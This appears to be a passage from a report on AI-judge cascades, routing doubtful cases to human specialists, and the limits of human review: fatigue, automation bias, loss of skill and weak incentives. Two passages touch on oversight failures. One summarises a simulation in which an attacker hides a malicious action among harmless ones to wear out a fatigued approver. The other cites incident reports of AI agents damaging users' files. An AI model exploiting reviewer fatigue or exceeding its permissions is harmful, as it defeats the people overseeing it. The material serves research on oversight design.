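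Most of those pairs were fairly easy. On the 270 harder ones, which require knowledge, mathematics or programming, Jev escalated 65% and the cascade scored 0.7 points below GPT-6, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then ran the cascade on 570 pairs from two new workloads, where Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. They used 100 labelled pairs from each workload to set stricter thresholds. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

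The researchers were willing to lose up to two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. When they accepted any threshold whose measured loss was within that limit, the true loss exceeded it in about 45% of simulated trials. Also allowing for sampling error, as Jung and colleagues do, reduced that share to about 5%.

Rao and Callison-Burch found less benefit in cascades that begin with Jev. They simulated cascades on nine sets of human-labelled items, with models cheaper than GPT-6 taking the doubtful cases. On six of the nine sets, the cascade was less accurate than the best single judge. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it was never more than 2.7 points better. But on seven of the sets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

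The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares the cascade with the model that takes over from Jev, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with the best judge available, which is sometimes Jev. Both find that the second judge cannot correct an error it shares with the first. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev reported complete confidence on 2,332 items and was wrong on about 50 of them. GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so sending the items to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing. Some of those roughly 50 errors may be in the reference labels rather than in Jev's verdicts.

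The invented firm also has little to save on model fees. GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments in this study, so it could check all 100,000 replies for about $1,200, little more than the cost of one missed fault. The firm should therefore decide whether to add such a model by counting the extra faults it catches and the extra false alarms it sends to people.

### From 90% agreement to 0.5% faults

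An agreement target of 80% or 90% is far too low for the help desk. If 10% of released replies were faulty, the help desk would send out 8,500 faulty replies each month instead of 300. Agreement is also the wrong measure when faults are rare, so the firm needs a limit on the share of released replies that are faulty.

The simplest way to certify such a limit is to label a random sample of passed replies and accept the threshold only if none is faulty. If the true fault rate were 0.5%, a sample of *n* replies would contain no faults with probability 0.995ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 598 replies. So if the firm finds no faults in 598 passed replies, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.5%.

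| Limit on faulty replies | Passed replies to check, with no fault found | Faults a month at that limit, in 85,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8,500 |
| 5% | 59 | 4,250 |
| 1% | 299 | 850 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 425 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 85 |

The 500 labelled pairs that Jung and colleagues used are too few to certify a 0.5% limit at this level of confidence. Even with no errors, they could show only that the error rate was below about 0.6%, and the 100 labels recommended in *JEV-as-a-Judge* could show only that it was below about 3%.

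A good pipeline will also often fail this test. The firm's true fault rate among passed replies is 0.35%, which meets the limit. But the chance that 598 of these replies contain no fault is about 12%, so the firm would wrongly reject its threshold about seven times out of eight. It can make this less likely by taking a larger sample and allowing some faults. For an 80% chance of passing, with the same 95% protection against passing a bad pipeline, it would have to label about 12,500 replies, or one in seven of those that the panel passes each month.

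The test needs reference labels. An ordinary reviewer who misses a fifth of the faults would make the fault rate look lower than it is. The firm also cannot rerun the test on fresh samples until one passes, because a pipeline that exceeds the limit would eventually pass by chance.

A panel can pass the test and still release some replies that are not worth releasing, because the limit applies to the average over all passed replies, while the cost rule applies to each reply separately. In the earlier table, the 10,000 doubtful replies had a fault rate of 1%, but the panel's passed replies as a whole would still meet the 0.5% limit.

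### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that the labelled items and the new ones come from the same source. Badshah and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new items together would not change the statistics. The condition fails if the shop changes its returns policy, the drafting model is updated or customers start asking about different things.

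The fault rate can rise even if the panel judges each kind of reply as well as before. Suppose 5% of the passed replies concern warranties, and 3% of those are faulty, compared with 0.21% of the others, for an overall rate of 0.35%. If a defective product then raises the warranty share to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.77%, and about 655 faulty replies go out instead of 300. The certificate no longer applies to the replies customers receive, even though the threshold and the models haven't changed.

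Something similar happened in *JEV-as-a-Judge* when GPT-5.6 Sol handled the doubtful cases instead of GPT-6. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them hard. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on the easier test pairs but 4.8 points lower on the harder ones. In simulations with GPT-6, separate thresholds for the two types of pair cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 5% to 0.6%. The firm could set separate thresholds for refunds, warranties and delivery questions, though each would need its own labelled sample.

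A threshold can remain reliable after some changes. Jung and colleagues chose thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from chatbots outside that group. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for a firm that changes its drafting model. But both groups answered the same kinds of question from users, so the result is little evidence that a threshold would hold for a new product line or returns policy.

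Changes in writing style can be more serious. Jev's confidence was a poorer guide when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Its ranking score was 0.76 on such pairs and 0.84 when both answers had the same style. On general answers with no source text to check them against, the score was 0.50, although Jev's average confidence was 0.91. If a new drafting model writes more polished replies, the firm's judges may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate. The firm should retest the threshold after any change to the drafting model, the judges, their instructions or the shop's rules.

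### Confident errors that the models share

A threshold escalates a reply only when the models' confidence in it is low. If all three models lack the delivery date, each may give "sound" a high probability for a late refund, report high confidence, repeat its verdict when asked again and agree with the other two. The missing date would then make all four signals misleading, and the reply would not be escalated.

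Rao and Callison-Burch found that this problem was worst among high-confidence verdicts, which a cascade accepts without further checks. On their seven sets of items with graded scores, other models repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of the errors in Jev's highest confidence band, a larger share than in any lower band. On one of these sets, a collection of essays by language learners, Jev's confidence did not separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones at all.

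A stricter threshold is an expensive way to catch such errors. In the invented firm's table, the panel confidently passed 75,000 replies containing 200 faults. Reading those replies would cost $300,000 and prevent $160,000 of damage. The automatic delivery-date lookup is cheaper, but it must run on every reply that promises a refund, however confident the models are.

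## Sending hard cases to the right specialist

The invented firm sends all 15,000 flagged replies to the same reviewers, who spend four minutes on each and miss a fifth of the faults, so about 340 faulty replies a month go out after a person has read them. Longer checks would catch some of these faults, but extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has never studied warranty law or who must apply a rule the shop never finished writing.

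### Five reasons why a case is hard

| Why the reply is hard | Example from the invented shop | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | The draft says that water damage voids a guarantee that the law requires | A warranty specialist |
| Unclear rules | The 14 days for returning a gift could run from delivery or from the birthday | Whoever owns the returns policy |
| Real disagreement | The draft offers a $10 voucher for a late parcel, which some reviewers find mean | Several reviewers |
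| High or irreversible stakes | The customer reports a swelling battery | A human, however confident the models are |
| Unfamiliar input | The customer asks about a product line that went on sale yesterday | A senior generalist |

Once a policy owner decides how the policy applies to gifts, that decision settles every later reply about them. If 40 such replies a month go to ordinary reviewers instead, each customer's answer depends on how their reviewer reads the policy, and another 40 replies need review the next month.

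Whether a $10 voucher is stingy is a matter of opinion, so adding reviewers won't settle it. Five reviewers at $4 each can show how opinion divides, but the firm still needs a rule for acting on a split, such as releasing the reply unless at least two of them object.

The firm should list in advance the kinds of case that must go to a human, however confident the panel is, and detect them from the customer's message. A search for words such as "swollen" and "smoke" would miss a customer who writes that her earphone case has gone puffy, so a model should also classify each message. Either a keyword match or the model's classification should be enough to call a human. If 500 messages a month qualify, checking those replies costs $2,000, as much as two missed faults. When a case belongs to several categories, the firm should route it by the stakes first. A swelling battery under an unclear warranty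 rule goes to a human at once, and the policy owner can clarify the rule later.

Cases that fit no category also go to the senior generalist, who either answers them or assigns them to someone else. She should record why each one was hard, so the firm can create a new category after a dozen similar cases.

### Doubt that an expert can resolve

If a model gives a reply a 50% chance of being sound, reviewers may be evenly split on such replies, or the model may lack information about them. An expert's verdict is valuable if the model lacks information, but adds little if reviewers are split. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) offers a way to tell the two cases apart.

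The AI judge first predicts how a group of experts would divide over an item. A small regression then estimates, from labels that people have already given, how many human labels that prediction is worth. Any real labels for the item are added to this number to give the total evidence *E*. One more label is then expected to reduce the squared error of the estimate by

$$\frac{G}{(E+1)^2}$$

where *G* measures how evenly opinion seems to divide. It is 0 for a unanimous group and 0.5 for an even split between two verdicts. Take two replies that both look evenly split. If one estimate has evidence worth 5 labels and the other has evidence worth 15, a further label is about seven times as valuable for the first reply. An escalation rule that looks only at the 50% treats both replies alike.

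Lail tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls, which stood in for disagreement. The estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with that spread and −0.12 with the error. The model's stated confidence was useless as a guide, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it allowed almost perfect predictions.

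The results on real disagreement are weaker. Lail used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and revealed between 0 and 10 labels per pair. Several rules each chose a tenth of the pairs for further labels. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed almost as much (14.3). Choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2, about the same as choosing at random (8.3). Lail's preplanned comparison, which used the formula above, was inconclusive.

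The simple rule did so well because nearly every prediction was worth about five labels in the regression, so differences in evidence came mostly from the label counts. The firm can use that rule without a regression by asking experts about the kinds of reply with the fewest human verdicts.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the same distinction to choose between accepting the model's answer, paying an expert and giving no answer. If releasing a reply has an expected cost of $100 and a $40 specialist would remove $90 of that, consulting her brings the total to $50. If she would remove only $10, the total rises to $130, and the firm should release the reply or ask the customer to clarify, whichever is cheaper. The method needs several labels per item to separate disagreement among people from gaps in the model's knowledge. It has little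 advantage over simpler rules when the items people disagree about are also the ones the model knows least about.

### Asking the model why it is unsure

A model can also report why it is uncertain. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tried this in content moderation, where a platform checks users' posts against its policies. The model answers yes or no, or reports that the evidence or the policy's definition is inconclusive. The paper proposes sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and updating the guidelines where the policy has gaps.

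A small regression combines these flags with the model's word probabilities and stated confidence to predict whether its verdict is right. In a test on about 900 verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, the reported cost was $38 with the regression, compared with $132 with the best single confidence signal.

These figures overstate the saving. The cost formula correctly assigns no cost to a mistake that a reviewer catches, but then also subtracts the cost of that mistake from the total. The table below removes this double credit. It uses the number of reviews from the paper and the number of missed mistakes calculated from the reported accuracy scores. The first cost column uses the paper's ratio, in which a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake. Both cost columns assume that reviewers correct every mistake they see.

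| Method | Mistakes let through | Reviews | Cost, in units of one mistake | Cost at the invented firm's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 150 | 0 | 150 | $150,000 |
| Best single signal | 33 | 331 | 245 | $34,324 |
| Regression | 45 | 148 | 140 | $45,592 |

At the moderators' costs, the regression is far cheaper than the single signal but only 7% cheaper than never calling a human. At the help desk's costs, the single signal is cheapest because it catches 12 more mistakes. A firm with different costs would have to reset the thresholds before comparing the methods. On short videos in 12 languages, the regression helped some models but not others.

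Removing the flags raised the reported cost, most visibly for two Gemini models, so the flags carry some information about errors. But Bachar and colleagues did not send any case to a senior reviewer or change any policy in their experiments, and they leave routing by reviewers' expertise to future work.

People also find it hard to say which cases are ambiguous. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked translations of English sentences into formulas. In one dataset of 275 entries, they found ambiguous sentences in 17.8%. Before discussing their verdicts, they disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of entries. A router trained on one person's ambiguity labels would learn many that a colleague disputes.

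The researchers also had AI models answer "yes", "no" or "?" for each formula. Directing people to the entries that looked wrong brought the dataset to 90% accuracy after they reviewed fewer than 20% of the entries, compared with over 76% without this guidance. But "?" covered both ambiguous sentences and the model's uncertainty, so the help desk would need a separate answer for each.

### Learning to defer

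Routing by a confidence threshold uses only the model's estimated chance of being right, so it can send a case to a person who would do worse than the model. In learning to defer, a program called a router also estimates each reviewer's chance of being right about the case, compares it with the model's, and assigns the case accordingly.

If one specialist is best at everything, this rule sends every case to her. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore add a limit on each reviewer's workload. Their system, DeCCaF, trains one model to judge the cases and another to predict when each reviewer will be right, giving more weight to costly errors. An assignment program then takes a whole batch of cases and solves

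$$\max \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1, \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le H_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the estimated chance that reviewer *j* is right about case *i*, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if *j* gets the case and 0 otherwise, and $H_j$ is the number of cases that *j* has time for.

Assigning the batch together can produce more correct verdicts than assigning each case as it arrives. Suppose Ana judges 90% of refund cases and 95% of warranty cases correctly, while Ben judges 85% and 60% correctly, and each has time for one case. If a refund case arrives first and goes to Ana because she is better at refunds, Ben gets the warranty case, and the expected number of correct verdicts is 1.50. Giving Ben the refund case and Ana the warranty case raises this to 1.80.

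Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier sharing the work. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with an earlier method that sends each case to the best reviewer who still has capacity. The average reduction was about 13% compared with random assignment.

The least favourable results came from the settings with costs closest to the invented firm's. When a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, the predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance. DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 trials in one of the two settings with that ratio, but in 22 of 25 in the other, perhaps because its estimates for the classifier were still useful. At the help desk, a missed fault costs 250 times as much as a false alarm, so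 the firm can't assume that such a router would beat random assignment.

A good router can also make its best reviewer look bad, because sending her the hardest cases lowers her measured accuracy and raises her colleagues'. The researchers suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, which allow a fair comparison and provide new data for training the router.

### When a $40 specialist pays

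Suppose the firm moves 1,500 of the 15,000 replies it escalates each month from reviewers who cost $4 per reply to specialists who cost $40. This adds 1,500 × $36, or $54,000 a month. If each missed fault costs $1,000, the specialists must catch at least 54 faults a month that the ordinary reviewers would have missed to cover the added cost.

If the firm picked the 1,500 replies at random, they would contain about 170 faults. Ordinary reviewers would miss only 34 of them, so even perfect specialists would leave the firm $20,000 worse off. Using specialists pays only if the router finds the replies that ordinary reviewers get wrong. For example, it might select 1,500 replies with 300 faults, of which ordinary reviewers would catch 150 and specialists 255. Catching the additional 105 faults would be worth $105,000, for a net gain of $51,000.

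Misrouting reduces this gain. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes a router that uses signals from inside one language model to predict which of several models will answer a query well. On tests of mathematics and programming, it chose the designated specialist model for about 72% of queries. For the others, the model it chose may also have answered correctly. But if the firm's router sent only 72% of replies to the right person and the rest gained nothing, the specialists would catch 54 extra faults instead of the 75 possible with perfect routing, and the firm would only break even.

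A specialist who receives the wrong case should be able to pass it on once, with a note explaining why. If the next person can't judge it either, the senior generalist should take it, so that the reply doesn't keep circulating while the customer waits. The firm should also ask specialists to judge the whole reply. Otherwise a warranty specialist may correct the sentence about repairs and overlook a false refund promise beside it.

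### Trying a specialised model before a specialised person

A model trained on warranty law might do some of the specialist's work for a few cents, or it might only have picked up a lawyer's writing style. *ScoutRoute* shows how often a router picks the designated model, but it doesn't test whether that model has any knowledge the others lack.

The firm can find out whether specialised models do better than general ones by testing both on warranty faults that all three panel models missed. It should test each model with and without the shop's warranty handbook, because a specialised product may owe its success to the documents that come with it.

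| Reviewer (all figures invented) | Faults caught, of 100 the panel missed |
|---|---|
| Another general model | 6 |
| Another general model, with the handbook | 41 |
| Specialised model | 22 |
| Specialised model, with the handbook | 45 |

In this example, the specialised model catches 16 more faults than the general model when neither has the handbook, so it does contain relevant knowledge. When both have the handbook, the difference is only four faults, which could be due to chance. The firm should give a general model the handbook and save the cost of the specialised one, provided the two raise false alarms on sound replies about equally often. Human specialists can then concentrate on cases where no document contains the answer, such as deciding whether a photograph shows misuse or a manufacturing defect.

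### When the specialists have a queue

If a specialist check takes 20 minutes, 1,500 checks a month take 500 hours, which is full-time work for three people. A product recall could add several hundred cases in a week, and every case sent to the queue would then delay those behind it.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its escalation rule. Its router calls an expert only when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. As the backlog grows, the waiting cost rises, so the router accepts answers it would otherwise have escalated. In the main simulation, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03. A query arrives every round, but the experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds. Without waiting costs, the router would escalate any answer less than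 75% likely to be right. Including them lowers that threshold to at most 69.4%, even when the queue is empty. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) balances similar costs for social platforms, where a harmful post can do damage before anyone reviews it.

This rule is reasonable for routine replies but dangerous for one about a swelling battery, because the model's draft would go out unread when the queue is full. The firm should hold such replies until a human is free, and meanwhile immediately send the customer safety advice that an expert has approved in advance. It should also keep some specialist time free for these cases.

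A router that learns on the job has a further difficulty, because it gets feedback on the model's accuracy only from the cases it escalates, and only after the expert has finished. A few correct answers at the start can make its estimate of that accuracy too high, and it then stops escalating similar cases, which would have provided the evidence to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues address this by using a cautious lower estimate until enough expert verdicts have arrived.

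Learning from expert verdicts mattered most on medical questions, where agreement between a model's repeated answers was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 sampled answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. A router that never learned, and treated the level of agreement as the chance of being right, incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning router. The simulations assume that experts are always right, so they show the effect of queues but not of specialists' mistakes.

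### Too few cases to train a router

There is no evidence from live language-model pipelines with human specialists. Bachar and colleagues used existing datasets, DeCCaF's tests simulated the analysts, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* simulated the queue. These studies do not show how often a deployed router would choose the wrong person, or how many more faults the right person would catch.

The firm may also lack the data to train such a router. DeCCaF was trained on about 2,900 verdicts per analyst. Five specialists sharing 1,500 replies a month would produce 300 verdicts a month each, so they would need almost ten months to reach that number, and the shop's products and rules would change in that time. DeCCaF also had the correct answer for every training case, while the help desk would have only its reviewer's decision unless someone else checked the reply.

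Those checks can be expensive, with *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) citing a price of up to $500 an hour for labels from cancer specialists. The paper's method reduces the number of labels needed to estimate how closely an AI judge's scores follow an expert's. It draws 20 samples and chooses the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. This required 32.5% fewer labels than random selection. The method could make testing a specialised model cheaper, but it does not show which specialist should receive which case.

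The firm should therefore begin with written rules, such as sending every flagged reply that mentions a repair to a warranty specialist. To test a rule, it can have an ordinary reviewer and a specialist read the same 300 replies independently, at a cost of $13,200, and ask a second specialist to settle their disagreements. If the specialist catches 18 faults that the ordinary reviewer misses, and misses three that the other catches, the net gain of 15 faults is worth $50 per reply, more than the extra $36 that a specialist costs. With so few faults, however, the true gain could be between about $21 and $79 per reply, so the firm should extend the test before it hires anyone.

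## Keeping the human reviewers effective

Escalation protects the invented firm's customers only if the reviewer who receives a faulty reply stops or corrects it. If she releases it, the customer gets the same reply as if it had never been flagged, and nobody may look at it again. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for American food benefits. In one version of the system, staff check the cases that the AI flags and give some unflagged cases an ordinary review. The results worsened more when staff failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI failed to flag errors, because flagged cases got no further review.

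A reviewer also needs the power to act on what she finds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means to do so.

At the invented firm, escalation cuts human reading by 85% and gives reviewers a queue with far more faults in it.

| | Humans read everything | Escalation, 80% caught | Escalation, 60% caught |
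|---|---|---|---|
| Replies read per month | 100,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Hours of reading | about 6,670 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those replies that are faulty | 2% | about 11% | about 11% |
| Faults that the reviewers miss | 400 | 340 | 680 |
| Faults that the panel never flags | none | 300 | 300 |
| Total misses | 400 | 640 | 980 |

The reviewers would have to catch 94% of the flagged faults to let through as few faults as full human reading does. Faults are more common in the flagged queue, which should help them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a smaller share of targets, and raised more false alarms, as targets became more common. But the catch rate could fall to 60% if the reviewers are tired, trust the AI too much, lose their skill or have little reason to read carefully.

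### Fatigue and capacity

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first half hour. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that many later experiments have found the same decline.

Software practitioners who supervise AI agents similarly reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Such reports cannot show how often careful approval would have prevented the damage.

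Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds fatigue into a model of a human who approves the actions of coding agents. A guard program gives each action a risk score and escalates those at or above a threshold. The chance that the human judges an escalated action correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of actions escalated so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 actions. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further action, until it reaches 20% at the ninetieth and stays there.

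A dangerous action gets through in this model when the guard fails to escalate it or the tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
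| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything does worse because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones reach her. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a reviewer capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, while a guard that escalated 26% blocked it until there were about 100.

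These results come from a simulation, and the peak in safety follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer's capacity were 125 or more, she would never tire in this test and escalating everything would be safest. The test used only 125 actions, which Turan chose to be hard and labelled without a second person. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary workload, as Turan acknowledges.

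Human experiments give the claim only partial support. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people took over a task from a machine. When the machine had been doing most of the work, people with a higher workload were less accurate afterwards, but fatigue made no difference. An earlier experiment did not find the workload effect. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searching for undersea threats with a machine's help still found about 80% of them after many hours awake. But they also reported threats in 72% to 80% of the cases that had none, so they were doing little better than guessing even when rested.

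None of these experiments tests whether escalating only some actions to humans is safer than escalating all of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer by comparing people who approve every action of an AI assistant with people whom the assistant consults only when unsure. But each participant supervises just 18 actions in about 15 minutes, too few to show what happens after hundreds.

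For the invented firm, the load on each reviewer matters more than the total hours. If it cuts its staff from forty to six when the panel takes over, each person still reads about 120 replies a day and is no less tired. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that motivation does not remove this limit. It gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

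### Automation bias

A rested reviewer may still accept the AI's judgment too readily. If the critic flags a faulty reply for the wrong reason, the reviewer may check only the critic's claim, find it mistaken and release the reply.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can check an AI's answers in fields they don't know. Each of 106 freelancers received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated which answer was right, then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

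The research questions made no significant difference. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer without any research would have done as well as either group.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research even when those answers were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Many treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote of a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

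In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed hard questions freely with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read arguments for both answers. Those who did not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who read them were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model scored higher than either the model or people alone. They suggest that participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This raises the score but leaves the model's answers unchecked on questions people can't answer themselves. A help-desk reviewer who corrects refund promises but accepts every statement about warranty law would be doing the same.

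The null results cover two simple protocols and people outside their own fields. A reviewer who knows the returns policy has a much easier task, so the firm should not assume that her checks are equally ineffective. People can also trust AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists. Those with an AI tool did no better on average than those without it, although the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and did not account for how often they and the tool were using the same information.

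### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also lose the knowledge they need to judge a reply. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator has when she must step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some based on self-reports, and does not measure how fast a reviewer's catch rate declines.

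A field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua shows how the decline might begin. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with a high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with a lower-quality AI stayed more alert and improved their own skills. This supports the worry about skill, although it shows that the recruiters with the better AI failed to learn, not that they lost skills they already had.

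At the invented firm, the reviewers used to read every kind of reply and now read only flagged ones. Someone hired after the change may never have written to a customer. She can follow a critic's note about the 14-day limit, but may not notice that the reply also answers the wrong question. This loss of skill would be hard to see in the firm's records, because the replies she wrongly releases look like false alarms by the panel.

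### Weak incentives when faults are rare

Careful reading takes effort, and most of it changes nothing when nearly every reply is sound. As AI makes fewer errors, a firm must pay reviewers more to make inspection worth their effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might then delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

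Suppose that reading a reply carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and raises her chance of catching a fault from 30% to 80%. The firm pays her a bonus for each correct verdict. If 2% of replies are faulty, careful reading raises her chance of a correct verdict by only one percentage point (0.02 × 0.5), so the bonus must be at least $100 to justify the effort. She would collect it on almost every reply, since most replies are sound and she would pass them anyway.

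About 11% of replies in the escalated queue are faulty, so the necessary bonus falls to about $18. Escalation therefore strengthens the reviewer's incentive, though $18 is still more than four times the $4 that a check now costs the firm. The improvement disappears if the drafting model gets better. If the model produced only 200 faulty replies a month and the panel flagged the same proportions as before, about 1.2% of the queue would be faulty and the bonus would have to exceed $160.

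Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort is at least

$$\frac{K}{p}$$

where *p* is the AI's error rate and *K* depends on the effort required. More elaborate rules don't escape the problem. Any rule that looks only at whether outputs are correct becomes unaffordable as *p* approaches zero, although the minimum payment may grow more slowly. The firm could pay only for confirmed faults, which the theorem doesn't cover. But someone would have to confirm each one, and with very rare faults a reviewer's pay would depend mostly on luck.

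The proof assumes that reviewers weigh effort against money and know the AI's error rate. Many people also read carefully out of professional pride or concern for the customer. Even so, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort when the AI was better, as the theory predicts.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The firm can address the incentive problem most directly by putting replies with known faults into the queue and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If these planted replies make up 5% of the queue, a $40 bonus makes careful reading worth the reviewer's $1 of effort, however few of the other replies are faulty. Yin and colleagues prove that such a scheme sustains effort at a finite cost, but they tested it with simulated reviewers, so its effect on real people's attention remains uncertain.

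Planted faults are useful even without a bonus, because they measure each reviewer's catch rate. At 5% of the queue, each of six reviewers would see about 130 a month. If one of them caught 60%, her true rate would probably be between 52% and 68%, clearly below the 80% the firm expects. The extra reading would take about 53 hours a month. The firm should take many of the faults from past errors, so that reviewers can't recognise them by their style. But past errors include only those that somebody noticed, so reviewers who score well may still miss other faults. The firm must also ensure that no planted reply reaches a customer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed planted fault to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

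An escalation budget limits how many replies each reviewer receives in a shift. In the earlier breakdown, 12,140 of the firm's 15,000 flagged replies had only one flag, and they contained 140 faults. If the firm released those replies unread, reviewers would be left with 2,860 replies containing 1,560 faults. If reviewers were catching 60% of faults before the cut, it would reduce total misses only if their catch rate then rose above about 65%. If the rate returned to 80%, misses would fall from 980 to 752. But if reviewers were already catching 80% before the cut, and still did afterward, misses would rise from 640 to 752.

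Only Turan's simulation and indirect human evidence support such a budget, so the firm should run its own trial. It can halve some reviewers' daily load for a month and compare the share of planted faults they catch with the share their colleagues catch. If the smaller load helps, the firm could hire more reviewers instead of releasing replies unread. Either way, replies about dangers such as swelling batteries should stay outside the budget.

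Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's verdict has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Participants in the confirmation-bias study gave their own estimates first and still became more confident in wrong answers. Because every participant estimated first, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without that step. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* compares the two orders, using 48 physicians whose AI assistant grew less reliable during the experiment. Only six reported the decline unprompted, three in each group. When the researchers asked directly, 10 of the 24 physicians who saw the AI's advice first had noticed it, compared with 8 of the 24 who judged first.

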